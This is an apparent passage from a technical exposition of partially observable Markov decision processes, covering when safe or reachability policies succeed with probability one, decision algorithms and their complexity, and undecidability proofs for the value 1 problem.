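A gap can also arise without hidden states. In the two-robot game of Brice and colleagues (October 2026), a guard scans one robot in each round, and the guard and both robots see the full state. If each robot crosses independently with probability ε per round, the team succeeds with probability 1 − ε.

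Without shared randomness, no policy lets the team succeed with probability one. The state is the same in every round until the game ends, so any policy amounts to a list of each robot's crossing probability in each round. The guard may know this list, because the team's policy has to work against every guard. The proof again has two cases.

1. In every round, at most one robot has a positive probability of crossing. Then the guard can always scan that robot, and the team never gets through.
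2. In some round, both robots have a positive probability of crossing. Up to the first such round, the guard can keep the team from getting through as in the first case. In that round the robots choose independently, so they both cross, and break, with a probability above zero.

Each robot needs to know what the other will do without the guard being able to predict it. A shared coin makes this possible, and the team gets through after two rounds on average. Without the coin, if each robot has some chance of crossing alone in a round, there is also some chance that both cross. The team can make this unlikely only by crossing rarely. For a 99 percent chance of success with the policy above, each robot crosses with probability 0.01 per round, and the game takes 100 rounds on average.

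As with the tiger, the gap depends on mistakes being irreversible. If someone repaired the robots after each collision, each robot could cross with probability 1/2 in every round, and they would get through with probability one. The gap also depends on the guard's freedom to choose. If the guard scanned each robot with probability 1/2 regardless of what the team did, the game would be a finite MDP. In every round, one robot could hide while the other tried to cross, and the team would again succeed with probability one.

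## Staying safe forever: why the difference disappears

An agent that only has to avoid the tiger can do so surely, by listening forever. Similarly, the glued joint never falls apart if it stays in the clamp. In these two cases a surely safe policy is easy to find, but a theorem covers every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations:

If, for every ε > 0, some policy enters a bad state with probability at most ε, then there is one policy that never enters a bad state, whatever happens.

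For safety objectives, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success are therefore the same. If for every failure rate above zero, however small, there is a policy that meets it, then there is also a single policy that never fails.

### Joining finite policies into an infinite one

The proof uses the fact that an agent that enters a bad state does so at some particular step. It has two parts.

1. Fix a number of steps n. There are only finitely many deterministic n-step policies, and each has some probability of entering a bad state within n steps. By assumption, some policy enters a bad state with probability at most ε over its whole course, so it does so within n steps with probability at most ε. If this policy is randomised, some deterministic policy does at least as well. The failure probabilities of the deterministic n-step policies therefore have infimum zero. Because there are only finitely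 many of them, one must be exactly zero. Call a policy with this failure probability a safe n-step policy.

2. There is now a safe policy for every n, but these policies may have nothing to do with each other. A robot could stay safe for ten steps by walking into a tunnel from which it cannot escape at step eleven. To find policies that fit together, link each safe policy for n + 1 steps to the safe n-step policy that it extends. This gives a tree that starts with the empty policy for zero steps. The tree is infinite, but each policy in it has only finitely many extensions by one step. König's lemma states that such a tree has an infinite branch. To find one, note that the empty policy has infinitely many descendants but finitely many children, so at least one child has infinitely many descendants. Move to that child and repeat. The branch prescribes an action for every history, however long.

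The resulting policy has probability zero of entering a bad state within n steps, for every n. Any possible sequence of events that entered a bad state would do so after finitely many steps, and those steps would have positive probability. So no possible sequence of events enters a bad state, and the policy is surely safe.

The first part of the proof fails for reachability because a policy that is very likely to reach the target eventually may be unlikely to reach it within n steps. In the glued-joint example, the best probability of success within n actions is 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. This is below one for every n, so no finite policy succeeds with probability one, and the proof needs such policies to join together.

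### What happens in the limit

A more general proof uses limits of policies. A sequence of deterministic policies converges to a policy π if, for every n, all policies from some point on agree with π for the first n steps. If there are finitely many actions and observations, every sequence of these policies has a convergent subsequence, which means the space of policies is compact.

Suppose each policy in a convergent sequence stays safe forever with probability at least v. For any n, the limit policy agrees with some member of the sequence for the first n steps, so it stays safe for n steps with probability at least v. Since this holds for every n, the limit policy stays safe forever with probability at least v. The safety probability is therefore upper semicontinuous, meaning that in the limit it can jump up but not down. For example, an agent that listens to the tiger k times and then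 always opens the left door stays safe with probability 1/2. As k grows, these policies converge to listening forever, which is safe with probability one.

By contrast, the probability of reaching a target can drop suddenly in the limit, as in the glued-joint example, where policies that wait longer and longer converge to "always wait".

It follows that a best safety policy always exists, even if the value is below one. A sequence of policies whose safety probabilities approach the value has a convergent subsequence, and the limit of that subsequence attains the value. In the workshop, the operator attains the value of 0.8 by repairing the machine at every step.

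Brice and colleagues use compactness to prove that almost-sure and limit-sure safety coincide for teams without shared randomness. For each m ≥ 2, they consider the set of team policies that stay safe with probability at least 1 − 1/m against every opponent. If safety is limit-sure, none of these sets is empty. Each set contains the next and is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. By compactness, some policy belongs to all the sets, and it is therefore safe with probability one. The result allows for opponents and randomised policies.

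### A floor on the probability of failure

The theorem also implies that if no policy is surely safe, there are an integer n and a constant c > 0 such that every policy enters a bad state within n steps with probability at least c.

If no policy is surely safe, then for some n there is no safe n-step policy, because if there were one for every n, a surely safe policy would exist by König's lemma. For that n, there are finitely many deterministic n-step policies, each with a positive failure probability, and c is the smallest of these probabilities. A randomised policy's failure probability is an average of theirs, so it is also at least c.

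For example, suppose the clamp on the glued joint crushes the wood if the agent waits a fourth time. The bad state is now a ruined joint, whether it has fallen apart or been crushed. As before, each wait sets wet glue with probability 1/2.

| Policy | Ruined within three actions | Ruined within four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 1 | 1 |
| Wait once, then commit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wait twice, then commit | 1/4 | 1/4 |
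| Wait three times, then commit | 0 | 1/8 |
| Wait four times | 0 | 1 |

Here n = 4 and c = 1/8. The agent can avoid all risk for three actions by waiting, but every policy ruins the joint within four actions with probability at least 1/8. If the clamp allowed twenty waits, c would be just below one in a million, but still above zero.

The proof with König's lemma does not show how small c can be. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol, 2011) gives an explicit bound for blind POMDPs. Suppose the agent knows the initial state, and let ℓ be the number of states and η the smallest positive transition probability. If some sequence of actions fails with probability below η^(2^ℓ), then some sequence fails with probability zero.

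1. Any path that can reach a bad state within 2^ℓ steps has probability at least η^(2^ℓ). This is more than the sequence's total failure probability, so there is no such path.
2. The belief support therefore contains no bad state during the first 2^ℓ steps. There are only 2^ℓ − 1 possible supports, so at least one of them must occur twice in that time.
3. The agent can repeat the actions between these two occurrences forever. It then meets only supports that it has already met, none of which contains a bad state.

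With three states and η = 1/2, the bound is 1/256. If even one sequence of actions fails with probability below this bound, sure safety is possible. Reachability has no such bound. In the original glued-joint example, some policies fail with probability below one in a million, but none succeeds with probability one.

For POMDPs with observations, *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar floor, ν^(2^ℓ − 1), where ν is the smallest positive probability of any combination of next state and observation. This floor can be far lower than the true one. For example, the joint in the crushing clamp can be modelled with nine states and ν = 1/2, which gives a floor of 2⁻⁵¹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, although the true floor is 1/8. The formula is mainly of theoretical value, because it shows that an algorithm can compute some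 floor from the description of the POMDP.

### Being safe and finishing a task

The gap returns when the agent must also reach a goal. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem must never meet the tiger and must also open a door at some point. It can satisfy either requirement surely, the first by listening forever and the second by opening the left door at once. But it can satisfy both together only limit-surely, by waiting for an ever larger lead before it opens a door. In the limit it listens forever, which is safe but fails the second requirement.

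Both robots at the guarded door can stay safe by hiding forever, but neither can get through without some risk of breaking.

A proof that an agent can be safe with probability arbitrarily close to one guarantees a surely safe policy only if safety is the whole objective. Even then, that policy may be one that does nothing. If the agent must also finish its task, there may be no policy that does both with probability one.

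With a deadline, the combined objective becomes a safety objective again if we add a clock to the state and count a missed deadline as a bad state. The theorem then applies, so either some policy is certain to finish the task safely and on time, or every policy's failure probability is at least some fixed positive number. In the tiger problem with ten steps, that number is about 0.56 percent. A later deadline lowers it, but never to zero.

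### Approximating the best safety probability

If no policy is surely safe, one may want to know how likely the best policy is to stay safe. Bertrand and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate this probability to any precision in every finite POMDP. No algorithm can do this for the best reachability probability.

An upper bound on the best probability of staying safe forever is easy to compute. For each n, an algorithm can go through all n-step policies and find the best probability of staying safe for n steps. As n grows, this bound falls towards the best probability of staying safe forever. But it may stay level for several steps and then fall again, so the algorithm cannot stop just because the bound has stopped changing. For the joint in the crushing clamp, the bound is 1 for one, two and three actions, and then drops to 7/8.

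The algorithm also needs a lower bound so that it can stop. It first lists all the belief supports from which some policy is surely safe. It then explores the agent's reachable beliefs step by step, stopping at any belief that assigns probability at least 1 − ε to a set on the list. There, the agent can switch to the surely safe policy for that set. This policy can fail only if the true state lies outside the set, which has probability at most ε.

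From every other belief, each policy has a positive probability of failing. There may be infinitely many of these beliefs, and the lowest probability of failing from each could in principle come arbitrarily close to zero. Bertrand and colleagues rule this out by ignoring states with probability below ε/ℓ. The remaining states each have probability at least ε/ℓ, and there are finitely many possible supports, so the probability of failing is at least some fixed β > 0 from all of these beliefs, whatever the policy. An agent that stayed among them forever would therefore fail with probability one. After enough steps, nearly all the probability lies either on failure or on beliefs where the algorithm has stopped, and the upper and lower bounds come as close together as required.

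Bertrand and colleagues illustrate why the algorithm should not wait for certainty. Their example has only one action, and one of the states is safe forever. As long as nothing bad has happened, the agent's belief in the safe state after n steps is (3ⁿ − 1)/(3ⁿ + 1), which is 0.5, 0.8 and about 0.93 for the first three steps. This belief never reaches one, so an algorithm that waited for certainty would never finish. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm can stop after three steps.

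An algorithm can approximate the best safety probability to any precision and still be unable to tell whether it exceeds a threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for any rational number λ strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide for every blind POMDP whether some policy stays safe with probability greater than λ. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the best probability is exactly 0.9. An algorithm can narrow it down to between 0.89 and 0.91, then to between 0.899 and 0.901, and so on, without ever determining whether it is above 0.9. The floor prevents this problem when the question is whether the best probability equals one. The best probability is either one or at most 1 − c, so an approximation with an error below c/2 is enough to tell which.

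### Infinitely many actions or states

The theorem can fail if the agent has infinitely many actions, even if it sees the full state. In an example by Bertrand and colleagues, the agent chooses among actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Action i leads to a bad state with probability 2⁻ⁱ and otherwise to a state that is safe forever. The agent can make the risk as small as it likes but cannot make it zero. The first part of the proof fails here because infinitely many positive numbers can have an infimum of zero.

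In another example, action i leads to the bad state after exactly i steps. For every n, the agent can stay safe for n steps with probability one by choosing action n + 1. But every action eventually leads to the bad state, so the best probability of staying safe forever is zero. König's lemma cannot combine the policies for finite numbers of steps into one that is safe forever, because the empty policy has infinitely many extensions.

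A best safety policy can still exist when there are infinitely many states. Bertrand and colleagues cite an older theorem for fully observed processes whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. By this theorem, if each state has only finitely many actions, there is a best safety policy that chooses actions based only on the current state. The theorem applies to the process whose states are the beliefs of a finite POMDP, so the POMDP has a best safety policy that depends only on the agent's current belief.

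With infinitely many states, however, there may be no smallest positive probability, and the formulas for the floor no longer apply. Suppose an agent starting in state i enters a bad state with probability 2⁻ⁱ, whatever it does. Each starting state then has its own floor, but no single floor above zero holds for all.

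## Checking whether success with probability one is possible

For every finite POMDP, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability one and, if so, produce such a policy. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) describes the policy and proves that it works. The algorithm uses belief supports instead of beliefs, and the search always ends because there are finitely many supports.

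The check has to consider whole supports, not just single states. In the tiger problem, the agent can succeed with probability one from the support {left} and from the support {right}, but not from {left, right}. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) note in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that if success with probability one is possible from a support, it is also possible from every subset, because the same policy must succeed from each state in the larger set.

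### The algorithm

Assume that the world stays in the target once it arrives there.

1. Put every belief support on a list.
2. Allow an action in a support if every support that the action can lead to is on the list. (Each observation that may follow the action gives one such support.)
3. For each support on the list and each state in it, look for a path to the target that uses only allowed actions. If any state in the support has no such path, delete the support.
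4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

Every step of a path must have positive probability. The search follows the state and the support together, since the support determines which actions are allowed. If the starting support is still on the list at the end, success with probability one is possible. To achieve it, the agent keeps track of its support and picks uniformly at random among the actions allowed there.

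In the glued joint example, the states are wet, set, held (the target) and broken (the dead end). An agent that starts with wet glue can only have the supports {wet}, {wet, set}, {broken} and {held, broken}, so we can ignore the others.

- In round 1, all actions are allowed. There is no path from "broken" to the target, so the algorithm deletes {broken} and {held, broken}. It keeps {wet} and {wet, set}, because the glue may set during a wait and the joint then holds when the agent commits.
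- In round 2, committing is no longer allowed, since it leads from {wet} to {broken} and from {wet, set} to {held, broken}. Waiting alone never reaches the target. The algorithm deletes both remaining supports, including the start, and the answer is no.

A variant of the example adds a light that can come on only if the glue has set. After each wait that ends with set glue, the light comes on with probability 0.1. Round 1 deletes the same two supports as before, but two new supports, {set} and {held}, remain.

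| Support | Allowed actions in round 2 | A path to the target |
|---|---|---|
| {wet} | wait | wait, see the light, commit |
| {wet, set} | wait | wait, see the light, commit |
| {set} | wait, commit | commit |
| {held} | wait, commit | already there |

Round 2 deletes nothing, so the start remains. The resulting policy waits until the light comes on, which takes 11 waits on average, and then tosses a coin at each step to decide between waiting and committing. It reaches the target after 13 steps on average. Committing as soon as the light comes on would save one step on average. But the allowed actions alone would let the agent wait forever, and the random choice prevents this.

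### Why the algorithm is correct

Call a support winning if some policy succeeds from it with probability one. The proof has two parts.

The algorithm never deletes a winning support. All winning supports are on the list at the start. Suppose they are all still on it, and take a policy that succeeds with probability one from one of them. The policy can only use actions that always lead to winning supports, since otherwise the agent would have a positive probability of reaching a support from which every policy might fail. Because those winning supports are still on the list, all the policy's actions are allowed. The policy must also be able to reach the target from every state in the support, because any of them may be the true state. So the paths that step 3 searches for exist, and the support stays on the list.

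Conversely, the random policy succeeds with probability one from every support that survives. Let N be the number of pairs consisting of a surviving support and a state in it, which is at most n · 2ⁿ⁻¹. From each pair, some path of at most N steps leads to the target, and the random policy follows it with probability at least c, where c > 0 is the same for every pair. If the agent has not reached the target after N steps, its current support and state again form such a pair, so the same bound applies to the next N steps. As in the proof for finite MDPs, the probability of not reaching the target within kN steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

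This also bounds the time needed to reach any desired success probability. If η is the smallest positive probability of any combination of next state and observation, and there are m actions, we can take c = (η/m)ᴺ. After N · ln(1/ε)/c steps, rounded up to whole blocks, the agent has reached the target with probability at least 1 − ε. A smaller ε requires more time, but the agent can use the same policy.

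For the joint with the light, blocks of two steps are enough. The worst case is wet glue. To succeed within a block, the glue must set, the light must come on and the agent must then choose to commit, which has probability 0.5 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.025. Since 0.975¹⁸² is just below 0.01, the agent has at least a 99 percent chance of success within 182 blocks, or 364 steps. An exact calculation gives 47 steps, so the bound is much higher than necessary.

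### How much memory and time a policy may need

The random policy needs one memory state for each surviving support, so its memory is at most exponential in the number of states. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that some problems require exponential memory. Its example uses rings with 2, 3, 5 and further prime numbers of places. The agent starts on a random ring, observes nothing, and moves one place along at each tick. Pressing a button takes it to the target if it is at the last place of its ring and to a dead end otherwise.

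With three rings, the agent has to count to 2 · 3 · 5 = 30, the first moment when it would be at the last place whichever ring it is on. A policy with fewer than 30 memory states, randomised or not, must return to an earlier memory state before then, so it either never presses the button or may press it too early. Ten rings have only 129 places in total, but the agent has to count to 6,469,693,230.

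The time can grow even faster. In a version by Chatterjee and colleagues, each tick sends the agent back to the start with probability 1/2. The agent can see when this happens, and chance then picks a ring again. Pressing the button at the right moment works only half the time and otherwise also sends the agent back. With three rings, an attempt succeeds only if the agent gets through 29 ticks in a row without being sent back and the button then works, which has probability 2⁻³⁰. The model has only 13 states, but any policy that succeeds with probability one needs at least a billion attempts on average. Adding a fourth ring with seven places raises this to about 10⁶³ attempts.

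A less cautious agent could press the button at a count of six, which is right for the rings with two and three places. It would succeed with probability only 1/2, but its game would end after 48 attempts on average. In a case like this, requiring success with probability one makes the policy useless in practice.

Some other policy is often much faster than the random one. Chatterjee and colleagues show how to approximate the shortest expected time among policies that succeed with probability one. The agent follows the best k-step plan that uses only allowed actions, then switches to the random policy. The algorithm increases k until the probability that the agent has not reached the target after k steps, multiplied by the longest expected time the random policy could still need, is below the desired error. The same method works for other costs if every step before the target costs a positive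 whole number. If costs can also be negative, the approximation problem is undecidable.

### How hard the question is

The algorithm may have to examine exponentially many supports, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that deciding almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete. This means the problem can be solved in exponential time, and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into it. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either.

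The proof translates the computations of an alternating Turing machine into a POMDP. An alternating Turing machine is a theoretical computer whose steps include choices by two sides, one trying to make it accept its input and the other trying to make it reject. In the POMDP, the agent makes the accepting side's choices and chance makes the rejecting side's. The machine always stops within a known number of steps, so if the rejecting side can win against a policy, chance makes the winning choices with positive probability. The policy then does not succeed with probability one.

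### Searching for policies with little memory

Many practical problems don't need exponential memory. The joint with the light needs only one memory state, because the policy can commit if the light has just come on and otherwise wait. In *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) prove that deciding whether some policy with a small fixed number of memory states succeeds with probability one is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed policy quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in every case.

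For a policy without memory, it is enough to choose which actions may follow each observation, because their exact probabilities don't matter as long as they are positive. The policy succeeds with probability one if, from every state that the agent can reach under it, some path that follows the policy leads to the target. Chatterjee and colleagues write these conditions as a logical formula whose variables record

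- which actions the policy may take after each observation;
- which states the agent can reach;
- from which states a path of at most k steps leads to the target.

The next step uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true or false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true. Policies with memory need extra variables for the memory states and their updates.

Their experiments compare this method with an algorithm that builds the belief supports explicitly. In Hallway, a robot that senses only nearby walls must reach a goal without entering a trap. In Escape, a robot must evade a randomly moving pursuer. In RockSample, a rover must collect samples from good rocks and is destroyed if it samples a bad one.

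| Problem | States | Explicit algorithm | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 11 × 8 grid | 3,573 | 129 s | 0.6 s |
| Hallway, 29 × 20 grid | 39,273 | over 30 min | 1,157 s |
| Escape, 9 × 9 grid | 6,564 | 689 s | 60 s |
| Escape, 12 × 12 grid | 20,739 | over 30 min | 505 s |
| RockSample, 9 rocks | 25,173 | 197 s | 79 s |

The policies found have two memory states for Hallway and RockSample and five for Escape. The times do not include writing the formula. The SAT solver only checks for policies with a given number of memory states, so if it finds none with two, there may still be one with three. If the explicit algorithm finds that success with probability one is impossible, that holds for all policies.

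Junges and colleagues combine small policies into larger ones. Their method finds a simple policy that succeeds from some supports, adds an action that means "follow that policy from here", and searches again. Every support it finds is winning, but it may miss some. It finished on all 12 of their test problems within 15 minutes each, while a standard model checker applied to the belief supports solved three. One problem the model checker could not solve has 65 states but about 3 · 10¹⁷ supports, and the new method finished it in 30 seconds. The supports it finds can also serve as a shield, which blocks any action that might lead a learning agent out of them.

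### Only the possible transitions matter

The algorithm checks only whether each probability is zero. For the joint with the light, the answer is the same however rarely the light comes on above set glue, as long as the probability isn't zero. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) counts this as an advantage because errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer.

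This holds only if the model is right about which events are possible. If the light could also come on above wet glue, even with probability one in a billion, the agent's support would never shrink to {set}. The answer would then change from yes to no, although the two lights are equally good for almost any practical purpose. Anyone who relies on a "yes" therefore has to justify every zero probability in the model, and these zeros are often idealisations.

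Chance still differs from an opponent, who could keep the light off forever. The algorithm therefore requires only that a path to the target exists, not that every path leads there.

The algorithm ignores probabilities, so it cannot determine whether success is limit-sure. In the tiger problem, it correctly finds that success with probability one is impossible, whether listening is right 85 percent of the time or 50 percent. Success is limit-sure only in the 85 percent case, where the value is one; in the 50 percent case, the value is 1/2.

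### Objectives about what happens infinitely often

Some tasks never end. A Büchi objective requires the world to visit a set of target states infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to its charger. A coBüchi objective requires the world to visit a set of bad states only finitely often, so that after some point no more errors occur. A parity objective, which can combine such requirements, gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even.

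| Objective | Almost-sure success, any policy | Almost-sure success, finite-memory policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi, parity | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

Belief supports no longer contain enough information for coBüchi objectives. Belly and colleagues show this with a two-state example, which works like an agent always waiting for the glue. After the first wait, its support is {wet, set} forever. With probability one, the glue is set from some point on, but the sequence of supports is also compatible with the glue staying wet forever. Belly and colleagues prove that supports are enough again in certain revealing POMDPs, where the agent repeatedly learns the exact state.

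The undecidability of parity objectives comes from limit-sure success. Suppose an agent without the light glues one joint after another, forever. To succeed, it must commit infinitely often while breaking only finitely many joints. If it waits n times before committing the nth joint, the expected number of broken joints is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Only finitely many joints therefore break with probability one, so the agent succeeds with probability one even though each joint has some chance of breaking.

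We can replace the joint with any blind task that the agent ends by choosing "stop". If the task has value one, the agent can make the risks shrink in the same way. If the value is v < 1, every attempt fails with probability at least 1 − v, whatever happened before, so an agent that keeps trying fails infinitely often with probability one. The series can therefore succeed with probability one exactly when the single task is limit-sure. An algorithm for almost-sure parity objectives would thus also decide limit-sure success in blind POMDPs, and Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can do that. The question is also undecidable for coBüchi objectives alone, but the proof is more complicated.

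In their 2013 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues argue that only finite-memory policies matter in practice, since no real controller has infinite memory. If only these policies are allowed, the question is decidable for all parity objectives. If a finite-memory policy succeeds with probability one, then so does one with at most 2³ᵈⁿ memory states, where d is how many different numbers are given to the states. But the restriction can change the answer. An agent with finite memory cannot keep waiting longer for each new joint, so if it commits infinitely often, infinitely many joints break with probability one.

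## Why no algorithm can check for success probabilities arbitrarily close to one

An algorithm that uses only belief supports cannot determine whether success is limit-sure, because it ignores the probabilities. No algorithm that uses the probabilities can answer the question correctly on all inputs either, however long it runs. Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) proved in *Probabilistic Automata on Finite words* that the question is undecidable in this sense, even for blind POMDPs. Researchers call the blind case the value 1 problem, and nobody knew before this proof whether an algorithm for it existed.

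### Magnifying a small advantage

The proof uses a small automaton with two letters, *check* and *sim*. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a simplified version with five states. Once the automaton enters the target or the dead end, it never leaves. The other three states behave as follows.

| State | Check | Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Start | left or right, with probability 1/2 each | stay |
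| Left | target | stay with probability x, otherwise back to start |
| Right | dead end | stay with probability 1 − x, otherwise back to start |

The agent knows x but observes nothing. Suppose it plays *check* once and then *sim* n times. The world is then on the left with probability p = xⁿ/2, on the right with probability q = (1 − x)ⁿ/2, and otherwise back at the start. For x = 0.6 and n = 18, p is about one in 20,000 and q about one in 29 million. The world is almost certainly back at the start, but the left is about 1,500 times as likely as the right. The next *check* ends the game if the world is on either side and otherwise begins a new round.

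If the agent plays N such rounds, N − 1 of them are settled, because each *check* settles the round before it. A settled round leads to the target with probability p, to the dead end with probability q, and to another round with probability 1 − p − q. Adding up the chances of reaching the target in each round gives

Pr(success) = p + (1 − p − q)p + … + (1 − p − q)ᴺ⁻²p = p/(p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ⁻¹).

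The factor p/(p + q) is the probability that the game ends well, given that it ends. It equals xⁿ/(xⁿ + (1 − x)ⁿ), which tends to one as n grows if x is above 1/2. The other factor is the probability that the game ends, and for a fixed n it tends to one as N grows. If x is above 1/2, the agent can therefore bring both factors as close to one as it likes by choosing a large enough n and then a large enough N, so the value is one.

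If x is at most 1/2, then p is at most q however often the agent plays *sim*. Every round is then at least as likely to end badly as to end well, so no plan succeeds with probability above 1/2. Playing *check* twice in a row achieves exactly 1/2. The value is therefore 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and one when x is larger.

When x is strictly between 1/2 and 1, success is limit-sure. It is not almost-sure, because the agent has to play *check* at least twice to reach the target, and the second *check* leads to the dead end with positive probability.

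Success with a probability near one can take extremely long. The formula gives these figures for a 99.9 percent chance of success.

| x | *Sim* per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 373 |
| 0.6 | 18 | about 158,000 |
| 0.51 | 173 | about 8.7 · 10⁵¹ |

At a billion letters per second, the plan for x = 0.51 would take about 5 · 10³⁷ years.

The factor p/(p + q) is the formula from the tiger problem, with n in place of the lead. An agent whose hearing is right 51 percent of the time also needs a lead of 173 for a 99.9 percent chance of success, but it reaches that lead after about 8,600 listens on average, because it hears each report and can let contradictory ones cancel out. The blind agent has to wait for a round in which n random steps in a row all leave the world on the same side.

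### Replacing x with another automaton

The value is easy to find when x is given explicitly, but hard when x is the acceptance probability of a second automaton A on a word that the agent chooses. Fijalkow replaces each *sim* with a simulation of A. The agent enters a word w letter by letter and finishes with a new letter, *end*. When the world is on the left, it stays there if A accepts w and returns to the start if A rejects w. When it is on the right, these outcomes are swapped. The word thus has the same effect as *sim* with x equal to A(w), the probability that A accepts w.

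If A accepts some word with probability above 1/2, the agent can use this word every time, and the value is one. If there is no such word, every word makes the right at least as likely as the left. This remains true if the agent uses different words w₁, w₂, … in one round, because the product of the A(wᵢ) is then at most the product of the 1 − A(wᵢ). The value is therefore at most 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish a value of one from a value of at most 1/2 could decide whether A accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

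Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, found an oversight in both published versions of this construction. An agent that leaves out *end* can sometimes still reach the target, if A is back in its initial state when the agent plays *check*. The result still holds, because such a move leads to the dead end as often as to the target and so cannot raise the success probability above 1/2. Giving A a new initial state to which it never returns also prevents such successes.

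### Post's correspondence problem

To complete the proof, we need to know that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. We can show this using a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. We are given a few types of card, each with one word of zeros and ones at the top and another at the bottom, and an unlimited supply of each type. The puzzle is to decide whether some cards can be laid in a row so that the top and bottom read the same. For example, if card F has 1 above 10 and card G has 01 above 1, the row F, G reads 101 at both the top and the bottom.

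No algorithm can solve this puzzle for every set of cards, because for any computer program, we can design cards whose rows record the program's steps and that have a matching row exactly when the program halts. Rote notes that the puzzle is undecidable even with only five types of card.

An automaton that reads the cards' names has too little memory to store the two rows, but it can compare them through its acceptance probability.

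1. Read each row as a binary fraction, so that 101 becomes 0.101, or 5/8. An automaton can accept with exactly this probability by tossing a fair coin at each digit. On heads, it accepts if the digit is 1 and rejects if it is 0. On tails, it goes on to the next digit. Digit i then decides the outcome with probability 2⁻ⁱ. Since 0.1 and 0.10 are equal, the automaton treats every digit as if it were followed by an extra 1.
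2. Let φ be the fraction for the top row and ψ the fraction for the bottom row. With probability 1/2 the automaton runs the procedure for the top row, and otherwise it runs the one for the bottom row with accepting and rejecting swapped. Its acceptance probability is E = 1/2 + (φ − ψ)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when the rows match.
3. Run two independent copies of this automaton, and accept if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. The probability of this is E(1 − E) = 1/4 − (φ − ψ)²/4. It is 1/4 if the rows match and smaller if they don't.
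4. For a row of m cards, all these probabilities are multiples of γᵐ for some fixed γ. A row that doesn't match therefore falls short of 1/4 by at least γᵐ. Adding γᵐ to every row's acceptance probability lifts the matching rows above 1/4 and leaves all others at or below it. Mixing in further fixed chances of accepting or rejecting keeps the probabilities valid and moves the threshold to 1/2.

With the extra ones, card F alone gives 0.11 at the top and 0.1101 at the bottom, or 0.75 and 0.8125. The automaton in step 3 accepts it with probability 1/4 − 1/1024, or about 0.249. The row F, G gives 0.110111 twice, so the automaton accepts it with probability exactly 1/4. (The automaton must also reject the empty row, which would otherwise count as a match.)

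In longer rows the difference can be far smaller than 1/1024, but any excess over 1/2, however small, gives the check automaton a value of one.

Rote points out that Fijalkow's short proof replaces step 4 with an invalid argument. Fijalkow infers that the question with "above 1/2" is undecidable from the fact that the questions with "at least 1/2" and "exactly 1/2" are. Step 4 fills this gap. Nasu and Honda had already used step 4 in 1969, in the first proof that the threshold question is undecidable.

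### Even a rough estimate is impossible

Fijalkow's theorem states that no algorithm answers "yes" for every blind POMDP with value one and "no" for every one with value at most 1/2. This holds even if the algorithm may give either answer or run forever when the value is strictly between 1/2 and 1. Fijalkow adds that any other number strictly between 0 and 1 can replace 1/2.

Therefore, no algorithm can estimate the value with a guaranteed error below 1/2. Suppose, for example, that an algorithm had an error of at most 0.49. Its estimate would be at least 0.51 whenever the value is one and at most 0.50 whenever the value is at most 0.01, so it would tell the two cases apart, which no algorithm can do. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, which is the best possible guarantee.

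Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved a similar result in 1989. For any small ε, no algorithm can distinguish automata that accept some word with probability above 1 − ε from automata that accept every word with probability below ε. In their proof, the word is a log of a computation by a simple computer with two counters, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The automaton uses coin flips to check that each counter value in the log follows from the one before, because it cannot count high enough to check this directly.

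To compare two numbers i and j, which appear in the log as blocks of i and j letters, the automaton uses four coins. As it reads the blocks, it tosses a red coin 2i times, an orange coin 2j times, and a blue and a green coin i + j times each. A coin is lucky if it shows only heads. If i = j, the red and orange pair is as likely to produce a lucky coin as the blue and green pair. If i and j differ, either the red or the orange coin gets fewer than i + j tosses, so the red and orange pair is more likely to produce one. Lucky coins are rare, so the automaton needs to read many copies of the log. Rote estimates that a log of m steps needs roughly 5 · 4^(m²) copies for a 99 percent chance of acceptance, which is about 5.6 · 10¹⁵ copies for five steps.

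Gimbert and Oualhadj showed that no algorithm can decide limit-sure success, that is, whether the value is exactly one. Condon and Lipton's result had left this question open. It was reasonable to hope for such an algorithm, because almost-sure reachability is decidable even though no algorithm can approximate the value.

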